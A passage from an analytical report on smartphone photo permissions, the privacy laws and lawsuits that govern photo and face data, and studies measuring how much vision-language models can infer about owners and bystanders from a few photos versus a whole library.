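None of these suggestions puts purposes into the phone's permissions. The CNIL's advice on the design of permissions explicitly leaves out those that approve an action for a specific purpose, such as Apple's prompt about tracking people across other companies' apps. The CNIL wants the phone to control what an app can read, while the company behind the app explains why and obtains consent. This is convenient for phone makers, who don't have to understand each company's business, but it leaves the phone with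 no record of the purpose to check the app's behaviour against.

### Analysis that stays on the phone

The collage app from the last section analysed photos on the phone and sent its developer only the words "probably pregnant". Whether the GDPR applies to that app depends on whether it processes the photos for the owner's purposes or the developer's.

The GDPR doesn't cover what people do with data for purely personal or household reasons. CNIL, the French data protection authority, extends this exemption to the company that supplies the software if the user starts and controls the processing, which must be solely on their behalf, and nobody else can access the data. One of its examples is a photo-retouching app that reads the gallery and sends nothing to its publisher's servers or the phone maker's. The GDPR doesn't apply to the publisher of such an app because it has only supplied a tool.

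The collage app fails both conditions as soon as it reports a pregnancy. The shopping app would be a closer case if it chose its pram advertisement on the phone, but the analysis would still be at least partly for the shop's benefit. Apple's Photos app is a harder case still, because it analyses pictures without the owner asking. CNIL considers a phone maker to be, at first sight, outside the GDPR where it only provides tools whose processing stays on the device. That covers most of what Photos does, but not its landmark queries, which leave the device in encrypted form.

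A second European law applies to the reading itself. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, quoted in Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines to Clarify Scope of EU Cookie Notice*, requires consent before anyone stores information on a person's device or gains access to information already there. People know it mainly from cookie banners. It applies even if the information isn't personal data, and CNIL lists the photo gallery among the things it protects when an app transmits the information over a network. The law makes exceptions for transmitting a communication and for what is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested. The second exception covers reading the candle photo to make a collage, but not reading it to estimate income.

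The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has tried to stop companies from avoiding this rule by moving the analysis onto the device. In a statement, its chair, Anu Talus, named local processing among the techniques its guidelines addressed (EDPB, 2023). The board adopted the final guidelines in October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted EDPB Guidelines 2/2023 on technical scope of Art. 5(3)*. Under this approach, two words that an app produces on the phone and sends to its maker would need consent just as the photos would.

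The guidelines are controversial. Mondaq's *EDPB Reiterates Its Broad Reading of the Cookie Rule* (2023) objects that they interpret "storage", "information" and "access" very widely, perhaps with unintended consequences. Companies with photo features might respond by adding consent windows for trivial operations, and owners might then pay less attention to the windows that matter.

### AI agents in Britain and inferences in California

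British law still follows the GDPR closely. In a January 2026 report, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warned that companies might define purposes too broadly so that an AI agent could take on open-ended tasks. It also foresaw agents using more personal data than a task requires and inferring sensitive facts that nobody had asked for. An agent told to send the best pictures of the children to the family every weekend could do both. To choose well, it has to look at pictures it won't send, and it could easily come across one taken in a hospital and infer that a child had been ill.

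California goes further than the GDPR in one respect, because the California Consumer Privacy Act explicitly covers inferences. It treats an inference as personal information if a business draws it from other personal information to profile someone's preferences, behaviour, abilities or other characteristics. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see these inferences even if the business generated them itself. The owner of the 700 photos could therefore ask a covered company whether its profile lists an employer, and the company couldn't refuse merely because the owner had never supplied one.

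Other rights are less certain. The right to delete covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and a business could argue that it produced an inference rather than collected it. The law also lets people limit how businesses use sensitive information, but only when a business collects or processes it to infer characteristics about them. That condition closely follows the logic of access by purpose. The law treats a service that merely stores a photographed doctor's letter differently from one that reads the letter to learn about its customer.

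The texts discussed so far differ in legal force.

| Text | Legal force | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR articles | Binding in the EU | Companies that decide how to use personal data, and their contractors |
| ePrivacy Directive, Article 5(3) | Binding through each country's own law | Anyone who reads or stores data on a device |
| C-184/20 | Binding interpretation of EU law | Courts and regulators, and through them companies |
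| Recital 51 | Guide to interpretation | Nobody directly |
| EDPB guidelines | Advice, with weight because regulators wrote it | Companies, if they want to avoid a dispute |
| CNIL, where it writes "must" | Restates existing law | App publishers and developers |
| CNIL, where it writes "recommends" | Advice, but a company should be able to justify another method | App publishers and developers |
| CNIL, where it describes "good practice" | Voluntary | Mostly phone makers and app stores |
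| ICO report on agents | Advice | Companies that build or use agents |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Binding in California | Businesses above certain thresholds |

The CNIL's suggestions for changing permissions on the phone itself are mostly voluntary, so Apple could usually ignore all of them without breaking the law.

### Putting inferences into the prompt

Radway and colleagues focus on the phone rather than the law. Most of their proposals would show owners, at different stages, what could be inferred from the data an app reads.

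**Consequences in the prompt.** Both systems would have to show a reason for each request and state the risks to the owner as well as what the app offers. The reasons developers already give on iPhones stress the benefits. Radway and colleagues suggest that the phone could add its own sentence. For location, it might warn that the company will probably be able to work out where the owner lives and works. A similar sentence for photos could mention family relationships and health. The CNIL suggests a link in the prompt to concrete examples of good and bad uses.

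A standard warning would be easy to introduce, but an honest backup service and a dishonest collage app would show the same one. Owners would learn what photos can reveal in general but would still have to guess what the company requesting access intends to do with theirs.

Under separate consent to inference, the owner would answer one question about reading the photos and another about inferring sensitive facts from them. The owner would allow the backup service to read the photos but not to make those inferences. Of the proposals, this is the closest to granting access by purpose, and the European list of sensitive data could supply the categories. It wouldn't cover inferences about employment, such as those drawn from the green lanyards, unless employment were added to the list.

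Before granting access, the owner could see a preview of what an app might infer, preferably produced on the phone. "This app could learn that you work beside the railway bridge" is more informative than "This app would like to access your photos." Participants in the PRIVA-SEE study became less comfortable about sharing photos after seeing such inferences about themselves, so previews would probably change some decisions. But the phone has to analyse the library to produce them, which creates another sensitive record on the device. A phone's small model could also miss what a company's larger one would find, so an owner who saw only harmless guesses might feel safer than they should.

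**Alerts about new photos.** A model on the phone would detect when the owner photographed something sensitive, such as a medical bill, and suggest protecting the photo. Radway and colleagues give the example of moving it to the hidden album. On an iPhone that wouldn't be enough, because an app with full access can read the hidden album too. The alert would need to offer stronger protection, such as a folder that no outside app could open.

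Apple's App Privacy Report records that an app used the photo library but not which photos it opened. A log of individual photos would let an owner see that a collage app had opened a doctor's letter and an ultrasound picture while making a birthday card. Such a log would work best for apps with a narrow purpose. A backup service is supposed to open every photo, so its log would look normal even if the company later misused the photos.

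Companies that supply AI models could forbid developers to use them for invasive inferences, and build in limits on inferring sensitive traits that an app hasn't declared. Radway and colleagues note that Apple's rules for its on-device model don't explicitly prohibit extracting private facts about users. Google's rules forbid using personal data without legally required consent, but an app like PRIVA-SEE has consent to read the photos. Changing these rules would take little work, and the model is a good place for a limit because the inference happens there.

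But a developer can choose another model. PRIVA-SEE used Llama 3.3, which anyone can download and run, so no supplier was monitoring the questions. A developer could also use one model to write innocuous captions ("a woman beside a desk", "a green lanyard on a coat") and combine them elsewhere, so each request would look like ordinary photo search.

### Vague purposes

A company that has to state a purpose can choose one that covers nearly everything, such as "improving our services" or "personalising your experience". Google's connection between Photos and Search already extends to Maps, Shopping and several other services. Assistants make the problem worse because their purpose is to do whatever the owner asks next, which nobody can specify in advance.

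European law forbids purposes as loose as these, but enforcement depends on a regulator noticing and objecting. It would be more practical to define a grant by what the software may conclude and who may see the results, rather than by the company's aims. "Read the text on receipts, don't estimate income, and show the results only to me" is easier to test than "help you manage your money". For an assistant, each request could set its own purpose. If a user asked about a number plate, the assistant could search for the plate but couldn't add anything it found along the way to a profile.

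This would handle many ordinary requests, but some would remain awkward. For example, an owner who asks what kind of car they can afford is more or less asking for an estimate of their income. Using the estimate for that answer is fine, but it is hard to ensure that the estimate is not kept afterwards.

### Tired owners

People already dismiss prompts without reading them, and most of these proposals would add more. If an app that now asks one question about photos had to ask separately about reading them, drawing sensitive conclusions from them and using them for advertising, an owner with 20 such apps would face 60 questions. Alerts about new photos and repeated permission requests would add to that.

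CNIL acknowledges the problem and advises apps to ask for consent when the owner uses a feature, rather than all at once on first opening. It also allows the phone's prompt to double as consent in simple cases, partly to spare people a second window. If phones treated sensitive inference as refused until an app asked for it, a feature that never infers anything sensitive could skip the question. Most of the 20 apps would then still ask only one question.

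However, that arrangement depends on a good default, which a phone maker or legislature chooses, not the owner. The fewer decisions owners make themselves, the more they rely on whoever set the default to have chosen well.

### What the phone cannot see

Even when the purpose is clear and the owner is attentive, the phone can't detect what happens to photos after they reach a server. It can record that an app uploaded the candle photo, but not whether the company used it to make a collage, estimate an income or both. App stores are no better able to find out. Radway and colleagues quote Google's admission that it "cannot make determinations on behalf of the developers" about how they handle data.

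The proposals only partly address this. Logs and network monitoring can catch an app that takes more than its purpose could need, and CNIL suggests that companies intercept their own apps' traffic to check that third-party code respects people's choices. Rules for models work only where the supplier controls the model. Otherwise, access by purpose relies on the law. A European regulator can demand access to a company's data and premises, and can fine it up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the basic principles, including purpose limitation. But the regulator first needs a reason to investigate, and neither the owner nor the regulator is likely to notice when an estimate of someone's income changes which advertisements they see.

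For simple features, sealed servers could help a phone check the purpose of access as well as the server's security. If outsiders had examined a server's software and found that it made collages and kept nothing, the phone could use attestation to confirm that the server was running that software. This would work much less well for a general vision-language model, because the same approved program can describe a birthday cake or estimate the price of the kitchen behind it, depending on the question it receives.

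## The case for limits that the owner's consent cannot lift

Choosing photos and approving purposes both leave the decision with the phone's owner. But a photo library also contains pictures of other people, and a person can waive only their own claims. The owner can let software study their own face, job and health, but can't agree to this for a friend, just as they can't sign the friend's medical release. On this view, some limits on photo software should apply even if the owner agrees to lift them.

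Another argument for these limits is that they protect owners from their own consent. Some inferences are so harmful, or so hard to foresee, that agreeing to them in advance means little. Someone who gave an app access to their photo library in 2019 couldn't have known what a 2026 model could infer from it, and few people would read a prompt that listed every possible conclusion about their debts, health and sex life. Employment law already limits consent in this way, since workers can't agree to less than the minimum wage.

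### A friend's child in forty photos

Suppose 40 of the 700 photos show Leo, a friend's six-year-old son who often plays with the owner's daughter. The gallery groups these pictures by face, and the owner labels the group with his name. Software that reads the group can work out Leo's birthday from the birthday candles and the photo dates, his school from his jumper, and the pool where he swims on Thursdays. An inhaler in three of the pictures suggests asthma. Leo's parents have never posted a picture of him, and they don't know the group exists.

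If the owner sets an app's access to "None", or only lets it add pictures, the app gets no information about Leo from the library, except from any photos an Android app took itself. If the owner selects 12 photos and Leo is in two of them, the app can group those two. With full access, it can group all 40 photos of him and any from his next party. The phone's own gallery groups them whichever setting the owner chooses.

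A strict setting therefore protects Leo well, but only if the owner happens to choose one. His parents see no prompt and have no setting to change. Even if they persuaded this owner to refuse every app, Leo would still be in the photo libraries of his grandparents and half his class.

### Whose consent Illinois requires

The best-known American law on this problem is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which the legislature passed unanimously in 2008 after a campaign led by the ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/15*, a company that wants to collect someone's biometric identifier must first tell that person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long. It must then get a written release from "the subject" or the subject's legally authorized representative. For Leo, a parent would ordinarily have to sign,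 and the owner's signature wouldn't count.

The act's definitions, in the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10*, cover a "scan of hand or face geometry" but exclude photographs. The owner can therefore keep all 40 pictures of Leo. The legal dispute is about the face model that software computes from them.

People can sue companies directly for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, and the Illinois Supreme Court has ruled that they don't have to prove actual harm. Illinois lawmakers amended the act in 2024 so that each person can recover once, instead of once per scan. A federal appeals court applied that change to pending cases in April 2026, as Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains.

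### The face-grouping cases

The lawsuits over Google Photos led to a large payment but no final ruling on whether face grouping needs a bystander's consent. In December 2018, a federal court ruled for Google in *Rivera v. Google* because the plaintiffs hadn't shown the concrete injury that federal courts require, according to Perkins Coie's *Google Defeats Biometric Privacy Lawsuit on Article III Standing Grounds* (2019).

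Google later settled a class action in an Illinois state court for $100 million. The class covered people who, while living in Illinois, appeared in a photo uploaded to Google Photos between May 2015 and April 2022, according to IAPP's *Google to pay settlement to Illinois residents for BIPA violations* (2022). They didn't need an account, so a child like Leo could have qualified. About 420,000 people were due $154 each. 9to5Google's *Google Photos face grouping has a new retention policy* reports that Google also introduced a new retention policy for face groups.

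A case against Facebook dealt with bystanders more directly. To suggest tags, Facebook turned every face in an uploaded photo into a numerical "face signature" and compared it with the faces of its users. A man without an account sued. The trial court thought the Illinois legislature couldn't have meant to require consent from strangers whom the company had no practical way to ask. In June 2024 the appeals court rejected that reasoning, but Facebook still won because the signatures couldn't identify people who weren't users. Mintz's *String Of Numbers Or Identifier* (2024) describes the ruling as a plausible path for other companies that offer face matching.

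That approach might not suit a photo library. According to Mintz, the court relied on the fact that Facebook kept no other data from non-users' faces that could be used to recognise them. A gallery keeps Leo's face group for years to recognise him in later pictures, and the owner may have labelled it with his name.

### Face data kept on the phone

In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, decided whether BIPA covers face data that never leaves the device. Samsung's preinstalled gallery app groups faces much as Google Photos does, using a template of each face. The plaintiffs said they couldn't turn this off and that Samsung had never asked for consent.

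The court ruled for Samsung. It reasoned that "possess", "collect", "capture" and "obtain" all require a company to have some control over the data, and that supplying the software isn't enough. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (FindLaw), the court compares Samsung to the maker of a camera lucida, a prism that helps an artist trace a face. The artist may capture someone's features, but the maker doesn't control the portraits. The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that Samsung could read, change or use the templates, or plausibly shown that the templates went to its servers with backed-up photos.

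The result is odd for bystanders. The court said that BIPA doesn't cover templates that "remain parked within the confines of the user's own personal device", though it recognised that the pictures include friends, family and passers-by. If the maker isn't collecting Leo's face data, the phone's owner presumably is. The act's definition of a "private entity" includes individuals, so read literally it might require the owner to get a release from Leo's parents. But it is hard to imagine anyone suing a friend over a photo album, and in practice nobody has to ask for a release.

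The ruling also gives companies a reason to keep face data on phones. A Washington Legal Foundation commentary (WLF, 2026) recommends that businesses do this, provided they can't access the data, and suggests letting users turn the feature off.

Apple's case is harder because its Photos app also syncs face data between an owner's devices through iCloud. The suit began in 2020 on behalf of device owners and other people in their photos, including children, according to *Class Action Claims Apple Photos’ Collection of Facial Data Violates Illinois Privacy*. In June 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel let it proceed as a class action. Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026) puts the possible size at 6.5 million people, which would mean damages of $6.5 billion to $32.5 billion. But Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric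 Suit* (2026) describes all three certified classes as iPhone users, so people in the photos who don't own iPhones, including children, may get nothing even if Apple loses.

Apple argued that it never controlled the synced data, because end-to-end encryption prevents it from reading them. Judge Rosenstengel disagreed on 30 September, holding that a company controls data if it can lock, move or delete them (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*). Nobody disputes that Apple had no written retention policy for the face data and didn't ask Illinois users for written consent. It is still undecided whether the data are scans of face geometry, whether they can identify anyone, and whether Apple controls the copies that stay on the phone. The judge dismissed the claims about cropped pictures of faces.

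| Case | Where the face data were | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos, federal court (2018) | Google's servers | Google won because the plaintiffs showed no concrete injury |
| Google Photos, state court (2022) | Google's servers | $100 million settlement |
| Facebook, non-users (2024) | Facebook's servers | Facebook won because the signatures couldn't identify non-users |
| Samsung Gallery (2026) | The phone | Samsung won because it didn't control the data |
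| Apple Photos (2026) | The phone and iCloud | Not yet decided |

After the last two cases, on-device processing is in a strong legal position in Illinois, but encryption is in a weaker one. A company may still need Leo's parents' signature even if its sealed design prevents it from learning anything about him.

### Texas and the Federal Trade Commission

The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* also forbids capturing a record of a person's face geometry "for a commercial purpose" without informing that person and getting their consent. The state's attorney general enforces the law, so Leo's parents couldn't sue under it. Since a 2026 amendment, training an AI system on images doesn't necessarily count as using biometrics if nobody uses the system to identify particular people, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

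Texas sued Google in 2022, partly over Google Photos. According to The Texas Tribune, the state argued that each scan has a commercial purpose, even if the owner just wants to find a picture, because it improves Google's technology and Google also sells photo storage. Google replied that only the account holder can see face groups, that people can turn the feature off, and that it doesn't use the photos for advertising.

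No court resolved that argument. In 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle the Photos claims along with others about location tracking and private browsing, according to Norton Rose Fulbright (2025), the law firm that represented Texas. Google said the deal required no new product changes and that it had already announced or made all the required policy changes (California Insider, *Google to Pay $1.4 Billion to Texas, Settle Data Privacy Case*). The settlement shows that ignoring bystanders can be expensive, but it did little to change how photo libraries treat them.

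The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further against Everalbum, a much smaller company that ran a photo storage app called Ever. Everalbum told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition unless they turned it on. According to the FTC's complaint, the company had turned it on automatically for nearly everyone and gave them no way to turn it off. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The Harvard law review JOLT Digest describes how Everalbum used customers' pictures to develop face recognition that it marketed to businesses.

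The 2021 order required Everalbum to get users' express consent before applying face recognition to their photos. The company also had to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures. Deleting the models protected bystanders too, since Everalbum could no longer use them. But the consent requirement applied only to users, so an Ever customer could still have agreed to face recognition on 40 pictures of someone else's son.

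Everalbum's defaults are also some of the best evidence that binding rules change products. The company exempted people in three US states and the European Union from the automatic setting. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, pointed to the biometric laws in Illinois, Washington and Texas and encouraged other states to pass their own, according to JD Supra.

### Criticism of consent

Even the Illinois act relies on consent and changes only who must give it. Some legal scholars think privacy law should rely on consent much less. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the law professor Daniel Solove argued that people can't manage their privacy through individual choices, however well companies inform them. They deal with too many companies to consider each one. They also decide about one piece of data at a time, while the harm often comes from combining pieces later,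 as with the green lanyards.

In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove proposed treating most privacy consent as a convenient fiction. Tapping "Allow" would give a company only a weak licence to use the data, and the company would still have to respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid creating unreasonable risks. An owner's tap might let a gallery app sort photos, but it wouldn't excuse the company for selling what the app inferred from them.

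In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that a company people trust with their data should have to act in their best interests, much as a lawyer must for a client. This duty of loyalty would work well against a collage app that reports its user's pregnancy. It would do less for Leo, who isn't the app's customer and has never trusted it with anything. A duty to avoid unreasonable risk suits bystanders better because it doesn't have to depend on a relationship with the company.

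Lawmakers can also ban particular inferences outright. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as measurements of a face, to deduce someone's race, religion, political opinions, union membership or sexual orientation, even if that person consents. The ban doesn't cover inferences about health or income, or inferences from non-biometric details in a picture, such as guessing a family's religion from the building behind them.

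Protective defaults are milder than limits the owner cannot lift. A gallery could leave children's faces ungrouped until the owner turned grouping on, or delete the face models of unnamed people. Most owners would probably keep these settings, since people usually keep defaults. But an owner who wanted a "Leo" album could still turn grouping on, so a default reduces the number of bystanders in face groups without giving any of them a right to stay out.

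### The case for leaving family albums alone

An obvious objection is that strict limits would take away something people like. Parents want to find pictures of their children, and PhotoBench showed that software does this badly unless it can recognise faces. Requiring a release from everyone pictured would be unworkable even for a single wedding album, which could need 120 signatures. Companies would probably respond by removing face grouping.

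Families have also long kept pictures of other people's children, often with names written on the back. The law mostly allows this. Illinois excludes photographs from its biometric privacy act, and European data protection law exempts purely household activities. On this view, a face group is a faster way to do what the owner could do by hand, and Leo is no worse off if his friend's mother can find the beach pictures in a second.

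Whether he is worse off depends on the use. Suppose one of the photos shows a note from his parents about a nut allergy. If the owner searches for it before a party, software that reads a child's medical details may keep him safe. The same fact could harm him years later if an insurer received it. A flat ban on inferring children's health would prevent both uses. Solove, one of the best-known critics of consent, supports part of the case against blanket bans in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), which argues that the law should regulate harm and risk instead of singling out sensitive kinds of data.

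The comparison with a paper album is convincing only while the results stay with the owner. A company that can use them can train a face recognition model, as Ever did with its users' photos, or compare the albums of 20 families to find every picture of the same boy. A photo lab could do neither with paper prints, even if they had names on the back.

### Where the two sides could agree

Both sides could accept face grouping that only helps owners search their own photos, without permission from everyone pictured. They could also agree that an owner's consent should never let a company train face recognition on bystanders, match them across different people's libraries, or use facts about them for advertising. The owner would lose almost nothing under these limits, since none of these uses helps anyone find a picture. The software could still find the allergy note when asked, as long as it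 didn't add the fact to a profile of Leo or send it to anyone else.

They would still disagree about face data that a company stores but can't read. Someone who cares mainly about harm would see little wrong with an encrypted copy of Leo's face group in iCloud, but someone who thinks the decision belongs to his parents would still want Apple to ask them.

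## How much a few photos reveal compared with a whole library

Limiting an app to selected photos is worth the trouble only if a few photos reveal much less than the whole library. Vision-language models have made that less certain. If a model could work out an owner's job, health and family from any dozen pictures, sharing only 12 photos out of 700 would keep the other 688 private but protect little else.

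The most direct test would have owners of real photo libraries select photos as they normally do, then compare what a model infers from the selection with what it infers from the whole library. None of the studies below did this. They looked at single photos, small sets or whole albums, and used different people, questions and models, so their scores can't be compared directly.

### Facts that one photo gives away

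Models can often tell where someone took a street photo even without its metadata, as the VeilLens tests showed. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not Where You Think* on 525 outdoor photos from six regions of the world, showing countryside, cities, homes and people. They removed the metadata and left out famous landmarks and anything that stated the place directly. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of the photos within a kilometre of the right spot and 58.5% within 25 kilometres. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 17.0% and 48.4%. Both are among their makers' cheaper models, so larger ones may do better.

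These photos are more like the ones people keep on their devices than the street scenes in the VeilLens tests are, but they aren't a typical library. None was taken indoors, and only 46 came from the researchers' own group. Most of the others came from public collections, which may have been in the models' training data. A library full of photos of meals, pets and living rooms would probably reveal fewer locations.

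Even so, sharing several photos gives the model several chances to locate one. Suppose four of the 12 photos an owner selects resemble those in the test, and Gemini has a 25.7% chance of locating each to within a kilometre, independently of the others. The chance that it locates at least one of them to within a kilometre is then 1 − 0.743⁴, or about 70%, though the company might not know which of the four answers was right. Weak clues within one picture can also combine to reveal identity and relationships, as Jin and colleagues point out.

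Facts such as income and occupation are harder to infer from one recording. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had published online. They asked AI models and 60 human judges to infer seven facts about each video's creator, and concluded that the models were far better than people.

The figures support a weaker conclusion. In its best result on occupation, GPT-4o-mini was right 76.9% of the time when it named one, compared with 29.9% for the human judges. But it answered "unknown" in 96.5% of cases, so it named the right occupation in under 3% of all cases. The human judges could also answer "unknown" but always guessed, so they named far more occupations correctly.

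A less cautious model, Qwen-VL-Max, gave an occupation for about three-quarters of the videos. It was right on 35% of those, or about 27% of all the videos, slightly below the human figure. On income, 18% of its answers were right, compared with about 17% expected from choosing among the six income bands at random. Most short glimpses of someone's life don't seem to reveal their income, at least not to 2025 models.

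Accuracy depended heavily on what the videos showed. Age estimates were 80% accurate for fashion videos but only about 22% accurate for videos of pets or travel. Across all seven facts, average accuracy rose from 12% when people were rarely visible to 39% when they were visible nearly all the time. If the same is true of photos, 12 landscapes reveal much less about their owner than 12 portraits.

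### Ten photos chosen for the purpose

An early study of small sets, from May 2025, looks much worse for limited access. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations. Each supplied ten photos and the true answers for 12 attributes:

- age, sex and region
- hygiene habits, daily routine and health
- spending power, income and occupation
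- personality type, social activity and tendency to lead

The researchers first gave the photos to ordinary models with a single prompt. They repeated this with different numbers of photos from 50 of the volunteers to see how much the number mattered. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Photos per person | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.2 | 51.2 |
| 7 | 72.5 | 64.7 |
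| 9 | 76.2 | 72.3 |
| 10 | 79.7 | 75.9 |
| 11 | 80.1 | 76.2 |

For Claude, going from five photos to ten added 17.5 points, and an eleventh added only 0.4. Taken at face value, this means about ten photos are enough for a model to infer nearly everything it can, so limiting an app to 12 would achieve almost nothing.

The levelling off at the end of the table is weak evidence. Liu and colleagues describe ten photos per person, so it is unclear where an eleventh came from. All four models' ten-photo scores are also identical to their scores for the full 251 people, which suggests that the ten-photo row doesn't come from the same 50 volunteers as the other rows.

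The way people chose the photos is a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues asked volunteers to pick ten that subtly reflected their attributes, then checked that the photos matched their answers. Some volunteers protected their privacy by supplying similar public images instead of their own; a nurse, for example, might have supplied a stock picture of a hospital corridor. The study therefore measures how well a model interprets ten photos chosen for their clues, rather than how often ten ordinary photos contain such clues. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in PhotoBench by using complete albums.

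The scoring was generous as well. Close answers earned partial credit on numerical attributes such as income and health. For age, region, occupation and personality type, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how close each answer was to the truth, including its own answers. So a score of 79.7 doesn't mean 79.7% of the answers were right. The researchers also found that Claude and ChatGPT-4o too often put people in higher socioeconomic groups, an error that would matter if a company used the results to set prices.

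The study is more informative about how models compare with people. The researchers built HolmesEye, a system in which several models examine the photos, compare them with one another and pool the results. Using Claude, it scored an average of 90.5. Fifty human judges, who could look at the photos as often as they liked and search the web, averaged 75.5. The gap was widest for income, occupation and spending power, where HolmesEye scored 92.3 and the judges 69.3. The judges took about eleven and a half minutes per person, and HolmesEye took under three and a half.

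Both sides had the same kind of revealing photos, so the choice of photos doesn't explain the gap, although a Claude grader may have favoured Claude's answers. The speed matters either way, because a company couldn't pay people to spend eleven minutes studying each customer's pictures, but it could run software on them.

Comparing the photos with one another was important to HolmesEye's performance. When the researchers switched that step off, the average score fell from 90.5 to 84.9, and the score for occupation fell from 94.3 to 79.6. The green lanyards example shows this process, which can happen within ten photos if they include the right ones.

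In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) more directly tested this ability to connect photos. They invented 40 people and gave each ten images and a written description, with details such as names, faces, addresses and journeys. Some questions asked whether two images belonged to the same person. Others required several steps, such as linking a face to a place and then that place to an identity.

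The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, scored 87.4%. A version one-eighth the size scored 87.1%, and models that small can run on some recent phones. So the maker of the collage app in the earlier example wouldn't need a large server to connect the ultrasound picture with the receipt.

GPT-5 scored only 46% because it refused 45% of the questions. When it answered, it was right 91% of the time, so its low score reflects training to refuse rather than a lack of ability. A developer who wants the answers can use a model that refuses less.

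Sun and colleagues included explicit identifiers, such as names and fingerprints, that made the connections possible, and they acknowledge that real evidence is noisier and less complete. Few owners would put an identity card and a medical record in the same selection of 12. The study's results are good evidence that models can connect clues across ten images, but they don't show how often ten ordinary photos contain such clues.

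### What a whole library adds

Measuring what a photo library reveals requires a complete list of true facts about its owner, and few people would publish that along with their photos. *PAL-Bench* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 50 invented people, with jobs, habits, relatives and friends. An image generator produced one to two years of photos for each person, an average of 733 per album.

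The AI systems received captions, readable text, times, rough locations and face groups that software had extracted from the pictures. They had to write a profile of the owner and the people in the owner's life without being asked specific questions, and cite the photos that supported each claim. The researchers then used three main methods to compare these profiles with the true facts, which were hidden from the systems.

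The owner-fact score is the share of the true facts about the owner that a profile contains, averaged over the 50 albums. False claims don't lower the score, so it measures how much a system finds rather than how reliable it is.

The identity score concerns everyone else. Let d be the share of the owner's friends, relatives and colleagues that the system discovers, and b the share of those it attaches to the right face group. The score is

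2db / (d + b).

If a system discovers 8 of 16 people and matches 4 of those 8 to the right face, d, b and the score are all 0.5. But only 4 of the 16 people, or 25%, have the right name on the right face, so the score overstates how well the system did.

The evidence score measures whether the cited photos support the correct claims. The next table compares a model that read a compressed version of the album in one pass with the researchers' system, which ran on two models. All scores are out of 100.

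| Measure | One pass | Researchers' system with GPT-5.4 | Researchers' system with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the owner | 40.1 | 60.6 | 61.4 |
| Identities | 23.4 | 47.9 | 56.5 |
| Identities, hard cases only | 16.2 | 26.8 | 37.9 |
| Evidence | 19.7 | 37.6 | 42.1 |

Even with the whole album, the best system in June 2026 missed almost four in ten facts about the owner. It did worse with other people, especially when a name appeared in one month and the matching face in another. Once it identified the right person, it usually got the relationship right too (89% of the time with Gemini). Newer models probably do better on all of this.

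Yan and colleagues also removed one kind of evidence at a time, in effect testing some of the finer grants proposed earlier. Without face groups, the system with GPT-5.4 could no longer identify anyone, but its score for finding facts about the owner rose slightly, to 61.6. A "no faces" grant would therefore protect bystanders but not the person granting it. Removing metadata such as location lowered the owner-fact score only to 59.2, and the identity score to 34.0. Removing the text lowered the owner-fact score most, to 34.1, and reduced the identity score to zero.

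This suggests that leaving out screenshots, letters and receipts would protect an owner more than removing locations. The effect is probably smaller in real life, because software could read text in 82.4% of the synthetic photos, far more than in real albums.

The researchers know this because they checked ten real ones. Ten volunteers each looked through 200 of their own photos and reported only totals, so no picture left their devices. In the typical album, 17% of the photos contained readable text. Each volunteer also listed 12 facts about themselves and counted the photos that it took to establish each one. The results speak in favour of limited access:

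- The median fact needed four photos.
- Of the 120 facts, 101 needed more than two photos, which leaves 19 that one or two photos could establish.
- For 79 facts, the evidence had to include at least two kinds of information, such as a face and some text.
- For 94 facts, it included something sensitive.

Ten people are too few to show what is typical of phone owners, and these ten chose the facts and judged the evidence themselves. Guessing a fact can also take fewer photos than establishing it. One photo of the owner in a nurse's uniform suggests their job, and three more taken on a ward over the year make it nearly certain. The first photo may be enough for a company that only wants to choose an advertisement.

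More photos can make a model less accurate. For *Personal AI Agent for Camera Roll VQA*, Nguyen, Singh and colleagues (2026) gathered 31,476 photos from 50 real people. Thirty of the collections came from phones, and their owners could remove any photos before sharing them. The rest came from a public archive. Annotators reviewed each collection and wrote 50 questions its owner might ask an assistant, each with three possible answers.

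Without any photos, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 30.0% of the questions correctly, about what it would get by guessing. With only the relevant photos, it answered 86.4% correctly. Adding the hundreds of other pictures in the collection lowered that to 76.5%.

Most of these questions were about a particular event, such as a meal after a rocket launch, and needed less evidence than the facts in the audit. The amount of data the model processed suggests that one or two photos were enough to answer a typical question. For such facts, whether an app has the right photo matters much more than whether it has 12 photos or 700. A photo is slightly harder to find among hundreds of others, but this protection is shrinking. With a search tool that Nguyen and colleagues built, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 4.1 out of 10 on open-ended answers, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5.8.

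### An illustration with 733 photos

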